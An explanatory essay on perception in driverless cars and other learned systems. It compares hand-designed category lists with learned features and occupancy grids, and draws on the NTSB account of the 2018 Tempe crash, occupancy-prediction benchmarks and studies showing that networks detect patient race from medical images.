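# Whether learned perception models escape the blind spots of hand-designed ontologies

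## What an observation model is and how it can be blind

Machine perception turns sensor readings into a description of the world. A driverless car's software, for example, converts camera images and laser measurements into a list of the vehicles, people and objects around it. Such a system can describe only the kinds of things, properties and relations that it is able to represent, which together are called its ontology. In a hand-designed model, people write down the categories, features or rules, whereas a learned model develops its internal features through training on data. Engineers take this furthest in end-to-end learning, where they train one model to go from raw input to final output with no hand-written stage in between.

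A blind spot is a task-relevant fact that a system either cannot register or registers but does not use. Designers create blind spots when they overlook such facts. Some researchers expect a model that learns from raw data to pick up what the designers missed. Others argue that the model develops its own blind spots because of its sensors, its data and its objective (the score that training is meant to improve). We need a more precise account of what perception involves to judge between these views.

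### From states to readings and back

An observation model describes how states of the world produce the readings that arrive at the model's input, or how to infer states from those readings. Roboticists write the forward direction, from states to readings, as a conditional probability, p(o|s), the chance of reading o when the world is in state s.

University of Washington's *Probabilistic Motion and Sensor Models* (2026), a set of lecture slides, shows how to build one for a range finder, a sensor that measures the distance to the nearest surface along a beam. The lecturers begin with what can cause a reading: an obstacle on the robot's map, cross-talk, an obstacle that the map lacks (a person, a piece of furniture), or a beam that misses every obstacle because it met glass or reflected away. Each cause gets its own probability curve, and the model is their weighted sum:

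p(o|s) = w₁p₁(o|s) + w₂p₂(o|s) + … + wₙpₙ(o|s), where the weights add up to 1.

Even this textbook case of a hand-designed model has a learned part. People write the list of causes and the general shape of each curve, and an algorithm then fits the numbers to recorded measurements. It assigns each measurement to the causes that probably produced it, re-estimates the curves from those assignments, and repeats.

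A car needs the opposite direction, since it has the readings and wants the state. Bayes' rule supplies it:

p(s|o) = p(o|s) p(s) / p(o),

where p(s) is the probability of the state before the reading came in, and p(o) is the sum of p(o|s) p(s) over all the states in the model. Lecture slides on robot mapping from the University of Edinburgh give two more direct routes to such an inverse. One is a rule of thumb, by which a map cell nearer than the measured distance counts as free and the cell otherwise gets a set score for being occupied. The other route draws a possible map, a robot position and a measurement at random, looks up whether the cell really was occupied, and trains a predictor on many such draws. The predictor is learned, but somebody had to write the procedure that draws the maps. If none of them contains a glass wall, the predictor never trains on one.

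Bayes' rule also gives zero probability to any state outside the model. The sum p(o) covers only the states in the model, so their probabilities add up to 1 whatever the reading. A neural network that spreads its probability over a fixed set of labels has the same limit. It can be unsure which label applies, but it cannot put probability on a label it lacks.

### A loose wheel on the road

Suppose a car has cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and a wheel that has come off a lorry is lying in the lane ahead. In a common design, information about the wheel passes through five stages.

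| Stage | What happens | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Light and laser pulses bounce off the wheel and reach the instruments; its smell and warmth reach none | People choose and mount the sensors |
| Input | Software shrinks the image and thins out the laser returns | People choose the resolution and format |
| Features | The network computes intermediate quantities, some of which respond to dark, curved edges | Training decides, inside a network layout that people chose |
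| Categories | The system matches the features to a label such as "car", "pedestrian" or "cyclist" | People write the list; training draws the boundaries |
| Output | The planning software receives a position, a label and a confidence score, and the car brakes or drives on | People set the thresholds and decide which sensor takes priority |

Training freely determines only the features, unless the model is end-to-end. An end-to-end model also learns its categories and output, because it maps pixels to a steering command without having to name objects such as the wheel. People still choose the sensors, input format, objective and training examples.

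### Missing channels, missing categories and discarded signals

A missing channel is a blind spot that arises because the signal never reaches the model's input. For example, a laser range finder's beam passes through a glass door, so the robot measures the distance to the wall behind it whether the door is shut or open. If s₁ and s₂ are the shut and open states, then p(o|s₁) = p(o|s₂) for every reading o, and by Bayes' rule the reading doesn't change the odds between them. More training can improve the model's prior estimate of how often doors are shut, but it can't enable the model to tell the two states apart from o.

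A model has a missing category when a signal reaches its input but the model cannot represent the signal's cause. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012), a review of how machines learn features, describes a person on holiday whose security company phones to report that the alarm at home has gone off. The obvious explanation is a burglar, but then the radio reports a minor earthquake nearby, and since earthquakes sometimes set off that alarm, the person worries less. The review uses the story to explain how causes compete to account for the same evidence, but it can also illustrate a missing category. If earthquakes were not on the householder's list of causes, the householder could only conclude that there was a burglar, even though the signal came through correctly. Similarly, a detector with no label for a loose wheel will classify it as some vehicle part or as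 background.

A model discards a signal when it could represent the signal but its rules or training suppress it. *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles* (Madala and Do, 2021) gives the example of a car whose software ranks its cameras above its lidar. The camera models miss a pedestrian whom the lidar detects, and the car ignores the lidar. Training can suppress a signal without any written rule, by making features insensitive to a variation that did not help on the training examples.

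Telling these apart matters because the remedies differ. A missing channel requires another sensor or a fuller input format, a missing category requires new labels, examples or features, and a discarded signal requires a change to the rule or objective that suppresses it. It also matters whether the blind spot belongs to one model or to the whole system. Madala and Do point out that a model for reading traffic signs may be unable to detect pedestrians while the car that uses it detects them with another model.

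### Most systems are a mixture

Observation models fall on a spectrum from hand-designed to learned. The range finder's model, with its written causes and fitted weights, is near the hand-designed end, while an end-to-end driving network is near the learned end. Many deployed systems are in between, using learned detectors for hand-designed categories. *Context-Awareness and Interpretability of Rare Occurrences* (Polavaram, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes vision applications as often using millions of training examples and billions of parameters to learn a few hundred labels.

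Their own system, built at the research organisation MITRE to find failures in driving perception, mixes learned and hand-written parts even more thoroughly. It uses two learned detectors: Faster R-CNN, which has a predefined set of classes, and GroundingDINO, which looks for whatever a text prompt names and so depends heavily on the prompt. CLIP, which matches image regions with words, catches some of what the detectors miss. The results go into an ontology whose categories and rules are written by hand. One rule looks for a wheel that is separate from any vehicle and close to a driveable lane, as in the example above. In a demonstration on street scenes, this rule flagged what the researchers call a detached wheel artefact. The ontology had a category for the loose wheel, but the learned detectors supplied doubtful evidence for it. In another demonstration, a small adversarial patch in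 the form of a stop sign made Faster R-CNN miss a large vehicle, and a written rule about traffic signs on vehicles flagged the problem. Polavaram and colleagues give no quantitative evaluation, so these cases show only that each part of a mixed system can fail where another part works.

### The case for learning

Bengio and colleagues argue that hand-designing features is laborious, and that people do it to compensate for algorithms that cannot extract the relevant information. It is also hard to know in advance which features will matter. They therefore want training to separate the causes that combine to produce the data (light sources, object shapes, surface materials) while discarding as little information as is practical.

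A scheme that puts every input into one of N exclusive categories can distinguish N situations, whereas N features that switch on and off independently can distinguish up to 2ᴺ. Twenty such features give about a million combinations. The features "wheel", "on the road" and "no vehicle attached" can therefore switch on together for the first time even if nobody listed that combination beforehand.

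The computer scientist Rich Sutton goes further in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which finds the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision over seventy years of AI research. Researchers built in their knowledge of the subject and made short-term gains, but general methods of search and learning that could exploit ever cheaper computation then overtook them. In vision, early programs searched for edges, generalised cylinders or SIFT features, which are hand-designed descriptions of image patches. Neural networks that keep little more than convolution (applying the same filter across the whole image) and a few invariances perform much better. Sutton concludes that, because the world's complexity is endless, designers should build in only methods that let a machine discover it for itself, leaving out even simple ideas of space, objects or symmetry.

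This history is persuasive, but it is about performance. A chess or Go program receives the whole board as input, so it cannot be missing a channel, and the rules of the game define the pieces. Speech and vision are more like driving, but a lower average error rate does not show which facts a system still misses. Bengio and colleagues also hypothesise that a model that has to compress its data should first prune the local variations least represented in the training data. That is sensible for the average case, but it should worry a safety engineer, because loose wheels on motorways are likely to be among the variations pruned.

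### The case for doubt

The opposing case draws on two bodies of research, neither specifically about ontologies. One concerns dataset shift. Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), observe that textbook methods assume a system will meet the same distribution of cases in use as in training, which is rarely true in practice. Their example is a spam filter that fails on new kinds of spam. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (2012), define shift as P_train(y, x) ≠ P_test(y, x), where x is the input and y is the right answer. One common cause is biased data collection. If remote sensors break down at different rates, for instance, the training data over-represent the places where the sensors kept working, and the model acquires the resulting gaps even though nobody wrote them into a list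 of categories.

Supporters of learning reply that a change in the inputs alone does no harm if the model has the true relation between input and answer, as Amos Storkey explains in the opening chapter of the 2009 book. A large enough model with varied enough data might come close to that relation. But data from one region of inputs need not determine the relation in another, and size has not eliminated the problem. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large general-purpose models, still reports occasional unacceptable errors under shift.

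Research on shortcuts explains why ordinary testing can overlook this. A shortcut is a signal, such as grass for recognizing cows, that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in the situations the model is meant for. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes the possible decision rules as nested sets. Some rules fit the training examples, some of those also pass a test on fresh examples from the same distribution, and only a few of these are what people intended. As long as the test resembles the training data, a shortcut and the intended rule can get the same score. Collecting more data of the same sort does not reliably separate them, because many shortcuts rest on real regularities, such as cows mostly standing on grass. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that data rarely constrain a model enough and cannot replace assumptions.

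The case for learning also allows some built-in assumptions, which narrows the disagreement. Sutton accepts convolution, and Bengio and colleagues list a page of general assumptions they would like to build in, such as that causes change slowly over time. The two sides still dispute how specific these assumptions should be and whether a model can reliably learn the rest from data.

Geirhos and colleagues also report an anecdote, from a personal communication, that both sides could cite as support. Rats in a maze seemed to tell subtle colours apart, which surprised the experimenters because a rat's retina supports crude colour vision at best. The rats were smelling the paint. The designers had not included smell in their description of the system, and the rats found this side channel unaided. When the experimenters controlled for smell, the apparent skill disappeared. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues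 (2026) found in *Invisible Shortcuts* that current image networks similarly pick up traces of camera settings and file compression that people cannot see. Those traces partly explain why some networks are good at detecting AI-generated images, and they also distort the recognition of ordinary objects.

### Fewer, different, or easier to repair

Arguments about learned perception often conflate three independent claims: that learned models have fewer blind spots, that they have different ones, and that theirs are easier to repair. Suppose a task has 100 relevant facts, of which a hand-designed model misses ten and a learned model misses six. If the hand-designed model detects two of those six, the learned model has both fewer blind spots and different ones. A system that ran both models could in principle miss only the four facts that both miss, provided it kept the right answer when the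 models disagreed.

To show that learned models have fewer blind spots than hand-designed ones, researchers would have to run both on the same task with the same sensors, and score them against a list of facts that came from neither the designers nor the training data. Accuracy on an ordinary test set is weak evidence because the test set usually has the same gaps as the training set. The score would also need weights, since missing a child is worse than missing a paper bag.

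To test the claim that the two models have different blind spots, a case-by-case record of which model missed what matters more than the total number of misses. If the hand-designed model also missed everything the learned model missed, the claim would be false. Madala and Do make a related comparison between what engineers know and what a learned model can detect. They note that the model may give the right output in a situation unknown to its engineers, and may also miss an object it recognised one frame earlier.

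Judging a repair requires measuring performance before and after the fix, on the targeted fault, related faults and everything that already worked. A missing channel cannot test this claim, because both kinds of model would need new input. For the other kinds of blind spot, early results on learned models are mixed. Stojnić and colleagues reduced networks' sensitivity to compression traces and found that sensitivity to other traces also fell, without a loss on later tasks. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) covers 124 misleading correlations and 15 large vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Further training on synthetic examples helped with correlations the models had not met, but reduced overall performance. A fair comparison would weigh such a loss in performance against the labour of adding a category to a hand-written system and checking that the new rule breaks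 none of the old ones. It would also have to test models on the road instead of on photo collections, since shortcut learning has so far received little attention in robotics, according to *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026).

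## How a hand-written list of categories goes blind

Critics of hand-designed perception usually complain that its designers left something off the list of categories. Later evidence can't correct the omission, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the evidence, and an unlisted state has a prior of zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley advised reserving zero priors for logical impossibilities. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Anyone who writes a closed list of categories breaks this rule, usually without meaning to.

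Suppose a car's software has three classes, and a reading comes in from a loose wheel.

| Class | Prior p(s) | Likelihood p(o\|s) | Product | Posterior p(s\|o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.38 |
| Pedestrian | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.006 | 0.46 |
| Bicyclist | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.15 |

The products add up to p(o) = 0.013, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. Suppose also that a typical reading from a real pedestrian has a likelihood of about 0.6 under "pedestrian". Then 0.02 is a very poor fit, and the other two classes fit even worse. The software still gives "pedestrian" 46 per cent, because the division keeps only the ratios between the likelihoods. Likelihoods of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.3 would produce the same posteriors. The bad fit shows up in p(o), which is thirty times smaller here than it would be with those higher likelihoods, but a system can detect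 this only if somebody has built a test that checks p(o).

More readings make the error worse, because each one doubles the odds of "pedestrian" against either of the other classes. After ten independent readings like the first, the software assigns a 99.8 per cent probability to the wheel being a pedestrian.

Adding a fourth class called "something else" avoids assigning zero probability to unlisted objects, but it doesn't guarantee that the system will put them in that class. If the new class has a prior of 0.01, with the other priors scaled down to make room, and a likelihood of 0.5 for this reading, its posterior is 28 per cent after one reading and 93 per cent after two. But somebody had to choose that 0.5, which is high for a class that must cover everything from mattresses to loose horses. If the class instead spreads its probability evenly over a hundred possible readings, each gets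 0.01, and its posterior after one reading is under 1 per cent.

The list creates the blind spot even when training sets the likelihoods, and people usually write the list.

People do not always write the list of categories with driving in mind. Mori, Brown and Peters (2023), in *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving*, found that developers largely take their classes from public datasets, whose definitions conflict with one another and have no clear connection to safety or law. The driving datasets they surveyed had at most 23 classes for object detection. As an alternative, Mori and colleagues went through the German road traffic regulations and grouped objects by how the rules require a car to behave towards them. For instance, a car may have to yield to a road user but not to a wild animal. The resulting 39 categories only partly matched those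 in the datasets.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 45 mph with a human operator in the driver's seat. The *Vehicle Automation Report* from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes how the software classified her in the last seconds before the crash.

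The software combined lidar, radar and camera data to track objects, and classified each as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other" (unknown). The class determined the object's presumed goal. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally have the goal of driving along that lane. An "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary, and as an obstacle only if it was directly in the car's path. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal either, but the software could project their path from their measured velocity as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions to predict its path.

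| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between static and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
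| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The woman was walking across the road from left to right the whole time. Each time the software changed her class, it treated her as a new object with no history and predicted that she would either stay where she was or travel along the lane she was crossing. At 1.5 seconds it planned to steer around her to the right, the direction she was walking. By 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked.

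The emergency rules then used up most of the remaining time. Uber's engineers had capped automatic braking at 7 m/s² and its jerk, the rate at which braking builds up, at 5 m/s³. If avoiding a collision needed more than that, the software held back its planned braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over. Uber told investigators it had added this pause because false alarms might otherwise cause needless extreme manoeuvres. If the car still could not avoid the collision within those limits after the pause, the software would sound an alert and begin to slow the car gradually, but it would not brake hard just to soften the impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit her, and the operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

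The car needed to act earlier, because stopping from 45 mph (20.1 m/s) takes about 42 m. At a constant deceleration of 7 m/s², it would stop in v²/2a = 20.1²/14, or about 29 m. But with jerk limited to 5 m/s³, the braking takes 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to reach that maximum. The car covers about 26 m in that time and another 16 or 17 m before it stops.

NTSB's final accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), puts the car about 350 feet (107 m) from the woman when the radar first detected her. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was still about 50 m away 2.6 seconds before impact, which left just enough room to stop. At 1.2 seconds before impact it was about 22 m away, too close to stop even if it had immediately braked at the full 7 m/s².

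Slowing down, even without stopping completely, would have given the woman more time to cross. The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have slowed the car, but it was off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated twenty variations of her movements, assuming its sensors worked ideally. According to the NTSB, the braking system avoided the collision in seventeen of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

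The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and "pedestrian" was on the list of classes, but the software had no category for the behaviour of crossing in the middle of a block. It also discarded the sequence of her earlier positions, which could have shown that she was moving towards the car's lane even if the software couldn't tell what she was.

People at Uber knew that pedestrians sometimes crossed mid-block, but the software's rules for predicting paths did not account for it. The fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, operators told the NTSB that they occasionally met such pedestrians, and their training prepared them for it.

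The crash is an ambiguous example for critics of hand-designed models, because the NTSB account of the automation does not explain how much of Uber's classifiers was learned. If they were largely learned, the switching between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" was a failure of the learned part, and the hand-written rule about tracking history made that failure far more dangerous.

The NTSB investigators attributed the crash mainly to the operator rather than the software. They said the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. She had been streaming a video and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

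The NTSB listed several contributing factors. Uber's group had assessed safety risks inadequately, supervised its operators ineffectively and done too little about automation complacency, the loss of attention that comes from watching a machine that usually works. The NTSB traced all three to a poor safety culture. It also cited the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing and the fact that the woman crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The classification failure appears in a separate finding that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from the kinds of limitation its system was known to have.

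When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, its software could now give a pedestrian the goal of crossing anywhere, and it kept an object's history when the class changed. Engineers had also removed the one-second pause, allowed hard braking to soften a crash and raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³, which by the same calculation as before cuts the stopping distance from 45 mph to about 32 m. Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software and told NTSB that this version classified the woman correctly at about 88 m, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and would have begun braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber ran this test itself, and because the new version contained other changes, the result does not show how much the new category contributed. It still supports the claim that hand-written rules are easy to repair once somebody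 has noticed the gap.

Noticing the gap beforehand is harder, though perhaps not in this case. Peter Ladkin, a safety specialist at Bielefeld University, wrote to a mailing list of safety engineers that a proper hazard analysis would surely have exposed such a poor set of categories. He added that the software recomputed an object's trajectory after each change of class, so it could have no rule for an object that was going to hit the car regardless of its class. Driscoll (2019), in *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, replied by asking why developers were so preoccupied with classifying obstacles. He proposed two classes: things that are dangerous to hit, and things light enough for the wind to carry, such as snow or plastic bags.

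### Mapping space without naming what is in it

Driscoll's question points to designers' best reply, which is to represent where things are without first deciding what they are. Roboticists have done this since the 1980s with occupancy grids, which divide the space around a robot into cells and store the probability that each cell is occupied. Every cell is either occupied or free, so the grid can represent even an object that no designer thought of.

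Write m for "this cell is occupied" and o₁ to oₜ for the readings so far. The odds of m are p(m)/(1 − p(m)). If the cell does not change, and the readings are independent of one another once we know whether the cell is occupied, Bayes' rule gives

odds(m | o₁, …, oₜ) = odds(m | oₜ) × odds(m | o₁, …, oₜ₋₁) / odds(m).

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

lₜ = lₜ₋₁ + log[p(m|oₜ) / (1 − p(m|oₜ))] − l₀.

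lₜ is the log-odds after t readings, and l₀ is the log-odds before any reading. The middle term comes from an inverse model like those described earlier, which turns one distance measurement into a probability for each cell along the beam.

Suppose a cell starts at 0.5, so that l₀ = 0, and three readings each suggest a probability of 0.7. Each adds log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, using natural logarithms. The total of 2.54 converts back to a probability of about 0.93. A reading of 0.3 would subtract 0.85 and cancel one of the three. Cromwell's rule applies here too, since a cell that started at probability zero would have log-odds of minus infinity, and no reading could change it. Starting every cell at 0.5 avoids this.

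The assumption that cells do not change causes trouble on a road. Ten readings of 0.3 take an empty cell to a log-odds of −8.5, and if a person then steps into it, the grid needs ten readings of 0.7 to get back to even odds. Programmers usually limit how far the log-odds can go, or let old evidence fade. With a correction like this, and software to track the movement of occupied cells, a grid could have helped in Tempe, because it assigns no classes and so no change of class would have erased the woman's earlier positions.

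### Training a network to fill the grid

A grid built directly from lidar covers only what the beams have hit. Researchers now train neural networks to predict a full three-dimensional grid of cells, called voxels, often from camera images alone and including parts of the scene that are out of sight. *Occ3D* (2023), a widely used benchmark for this task, gives unfamiliar objects as a main reason for predicting such grids. Its "general objects" label marks voxels that are occupied by something unknown, and its examples are a dustbin, a shopping cart, a board on the pavement and a flying banner.

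Most of these networks also predict a class for each voxel, so they still depend on a hand-written list of categories. *CGOcc* (2026) describes the usual setup for Occ3D's driving scenes. Six cameras cover a space 80 m by 80 m and 6.4 m high, which the grid divides into 200 × 200 × 16 = 640,000 voxels, each 0.4 m across. The network labels every voxel as free or as one of 17 occupied classes, and the researchers score only the voxels that the cameras can see.

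The standard score is intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts the voxels that are correctly occupied, FP those wrongly marked as occupied and FN the occupied ones that the network missed. Researchers can merge all the occupied classes and compute a single IoU, which measures shape alone. They can also compute one for each class and average them, which gives the mean IoU.

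The best version of the model in *ProOOD* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) scored 46.75 per cent with the classes merged, but a mean of only 18.12 per cent across classes and 2.5 per cent for people. A network could miss every person in the test set and its merged score would hardly change, because people make up only 0.07 per cent of the labelled voxels in that dataset, while vegetation, roads, buildings and pavements make up about 80 per cent. The gap between the scores is therefore weaker support for the class-free approach than it first appears, even though the network finds occupied space much more reliably than it names what occupies it.

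Scores for the catch-all class are also low. *Gau-Occ* (2026) lists seven camera-based models that score between 54.5 and 62.9 per cent on cars, but only between 11.7 and 16.9 on "others". A higher average does not necessarily mean a higher score on this class. *DualPathOcc* (2026) reports a mean of 37.37 per cent, the highest among the models it compares that use images from a single moment. Compared with the runner-up, it gained on eleven classes, including trailers and barriers, and lost on six: "others", bicycles, motorcycles, pedestrians, traffic cones and "other flat" surfaces. Most of those six are small, and several are people or the vehicles they ride. Some headline figures leave out unknown objects altogether, as in *VGOcc* (2026), which uses labels with an "unknown" class but averages only the named classes.

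Scores can fall to zero away from city streets. *UnsOcc* (2026) tests models on data from an open-pit mine, where pedestrians make up 0.007 per cent of the data. It lists five camera-based models that all score 0.00 on pedestrians, though two of them reach about 60 per cent on the driveable surface.

Low class scores on "others" and pedestrians don't prove that the network marked the space as empty. If a network marks a shopping cart as occupied but labels it a barrier, the mistake lowers the class score, yet the car will still avoid the cart.

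Sometimes, however, the network does leave the space almost empty. Zhang and colleagues show a scene containing an item of clothing, a kind of object absent from training, where an existing network predicted only a few scattered voxels. Their own method filled in its shape much better. They also found that networks tend to force unfamiliar objects into rare known classes. The clothing is only one example, so we can't infer from it how often this happens, but it shows that a learned grid can lose an unfamiliar object's shape as well as its name. A hand-designed grid would have raised the estimated probability that the object's cells were occupied if the object returned the laser pulse, whereas the learned network fills the grid with shapes like those in its training data.

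Better evidence would come from measuring how much of each unfamiliar object a network fills in, whatever label it uses. *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (2025) provides suitable test data, with 26 kinds of synthetic object added to real road scenes and a further set containing real outliers. Zhang and colleagues used these sets, but their main results measure how well the network predicts the occupancy of whole scenes and flags unknown objects.

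Other researchers are reducing the role of the class list in training. For indoor scenes, *LegoOcc++* (2026) trains the shape of the grid on labels that only distinguish occupied from empty, and is meant to let users specify categories in words afterwards. For street scenes, it learns shape by comparing neighbouring video frames, without occupancy labels, though the evaluation still uses 15 fixed categories. Existing methods also generalise poorly because they depend on labels from the same kind of scene and on knowing the exact camera positions. *OccAny* (2026) addresses this with a model that works with uncalibrated cameras in unfamiliar cities and remains competitive with some methods trained on the test domain. These are promising steps towards Driscoll's proposal, but they make the grid depend more on what the training data contained.

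### What an occupied cell leaves out

Even a perfectly accurate grid would omit facts that a driver needs. The glass door described earlier also makes the grid less accurate with each reading, because every beam that passes through the glass counts as evidence that the door's cell is free. Three such readings, each giving a 0.3 probability that the cell is occupied, lower the grid's estimate from 0.5 to about 0.07.

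The grid can correctly describe a hole as free space where there should be road, and the car can still drive into it, because planners route cars through free space. To avoid the hole, the planner also needs information about whether there is a surface that will bear the car's weight. The Occ3D classes include a driveable surface, but that is another category on a hand-written list. With voxels 0.4 m high, a pothole 10 cm deep may not show up.

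Coarse voxels make it hard to represent thin obstacles, such as a chain across a car park entrance. A chain about 1 cm thick fills roughly 0.05 per cent of a 0.4 m voxel that it crosses. If the labelling rule marks that voxel as free, the labels omit the chain. If it marks the voxel as occupied, a twig can also make a voxel count as occupied, and the car may stop for every overhanging branch. Smaller voxels help, but halving their width multiplies their number by eight.

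Driscoll's second class creates a similar difficulty. A plastic bag and a lump of concrete can occupy the same grid cells, and a car that brakes hard for both will sometimes be hit from behind. Uber added its one-second pause because it feared such false alarms. Driscoll doubted that cars would soon tell a streak of blown snow from a hard-packed drift. His two classes still require the car to judge weight and hardness, which the grid does not record.

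The law requires even more distinctions. About half of the 39 categories that Mori and colleagues derived from the German regulations are for things a car cannot collide with, such as locations. When a car can collide with an object, it also matters what the object is. Mori and colleagues point out that mistaking a child for a dog may be worse than mistaking a dog for a child, and in an occupancy grid a child and a dog differ only in shape.

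Intentions are the hardest to add. Engineers can attach a velocity to each occupied cell, and in Tempe that might have been enough, because the woman was already walking. But a person waiting at the kerb has zero velocity, just like the post next to her, and she may still step into the road. Software that allows for this needs some representation of people as things that may start to move, either written by engineers or, as in end-to-end driving, learned in training.

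## How training on raw data finds signals nobody specified

An end-to-end driving network can learn that a person at the kerb may step out, even if no engineer wrote this down. It can learn this if something in the images, such as a turned head, helps predict what the human drivers in its training data did next. It learns through changes to its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one quantity in the network affects another.

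### How a weight comes to use an unnamed signal

Take a model that predicts a target y as a weighted sum of its inputs, ŷ = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. Its loss, the score that training reduces, is half the average squared error, L = ½E[(y − ŷ)²], where E stands for the average over the training examples. The gradient for one weight is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases:

∂L/∂wⱼ = −E[(y − ŷ)xⱼ].

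Gradient descent moves each weight a small step against its gradient, so the weight wⱼ on input xⱼ changes in proportion to E[(y − ŷ)xⱼ], where y − ŷ is the remaining error. If xⱼ averages zero, this expectation is the covariance between xⱼ and the error. The update doesn't depend on what xⱼ means or whether anyone has named it.

Suppose a linear model has two uncorrelated inputs, and we scale them and the target to have mean 0 and variance 1. Experts know about the first input, whose correlation with the target is 0.6, but nobody has noticed the second, whose correlation is 0.3. During training, the two weights start at zero, grow in the ratio 2:1, and settle at 0.6 and 0.3. The mean squared error falls from 1 to 1 − 0.36 − 0.09 = 0.55. If a designer had given the model only the known input, the error could not have fallen below 0.64.

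An input keeps its weight in training only if it helps predict the target in a way the other inputs don't. Suppose the second input predicts the target only through its correlation of 0.5 with the first. Its correlation with the target is still 0.3, so its weight initially rises. But as the first input's weight approaches 0.6, the remaining error no longer correlates with the second input, whose weight falls back to zero.

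Gradient descent also learns from chance correlations. In a sample of 1,000 examples, an irrelevant input typically has a correlation of about 1/√1000, or 0.03, with the target, and the highest correlation among ten thousand such inputs will be about 0.12. More data shrinks these chance correlations, but gradient descent's formula doesn't distinguish them from real signals.

In a deep network, the gradient for each weight is again the average of a product, this time of the quantity entering the weight and an error signal that the algorithm passes back from the output. Training also adjusts the earlier weights that produce those quantities, so the network can build a new statistic if that reduces the error. An image of 224 × 224 pixels contains about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels, and the relation within any pair could carry information. To use a statistic, the network still has to receive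 the signal, be able to compute the statistic, and be able to reach it through small changes to the weights. Gradients aren't essential, since artificial evolution has found side channels in electronic circuits by trial and selection.

### Race in medical images

Radiologists widely assumed that they could not tell a patient's race from a scan, so their work did not depend on race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) tested whether standard neural networks could. They used patients' self-reported race and treated it as a social category rather than a biological one.

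The measure was the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For Black patients, it is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen Black patient a higher score for "Black" than a randomly chosen patient from another group. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Images | Patients in the dataset used for training | AUC on the same dataset | AUC on other datasets |
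|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (three datasets) | 53,073; 65,400; 90,518 | 0.94 to 0.99 | 0.96 to 0.98 |
| Chest CT | 512 | 0.96 | 0.87 and 0.90 |
| Mammograms | 27,160 | 0.81 | None reported |
| Neck X-rays | 997 | 0.92 | None reported |
| Hand X-rays | 691 | 0.87 or 0.91 (the paper gives both) | None reported |

The CT and mammogram figures combine all the images from each examination. Jabbour and colleagues found a weaker signal, with an AUC of only 0.66 on 1,296 chest X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues thought this might be due to the way that team reused an already trained network, but couldn't check without access to the data.

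Gichoya and colleagues then tested whether ordinary differences between patients, such as build or disease, could explain the result. Body-mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the image networks still reached 0.92 to 0.99 among patients of similar build. Breast density gave an AUC of 0.54, or 0.61 with age added, compared with 0.81 for the mammograms. The patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Among patients whose X-rays showed no disease, the AUC for Black patients was 0.95, about the same as when all patients were included. A model that combined age, sex, disease and build reached 0.65.

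Bone density was another possible explanation, because Black patients have denser bones on average. The researchers clipped the brightest parts of the X-rays, where bone shows up, and the AUC stayed at 0.96 on one dataset and 0.95 on another, but they could not check whether some bone remained visible. The weakest part of the case against disease as an explanation is that the AUC fell to 0.75 when they trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases across groups, though balancing may have left fewer images to train on.

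The researchers also degraded the images. A low-pass filter keeps broad shapes and removes fine texture, and the networks' performance held up until the images were badly blurred. A high-pass filter does the opposite. Networks trained on high-pass images could still recognise race when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays. At a resolution of 160 × 160 pixels, the AUC was above 0.95, and it was still better than chance at 4 × 4. When the researchers cut the images into a 3 × 3 grid, a single square was usually enough to predict race almost as well as the whole image.

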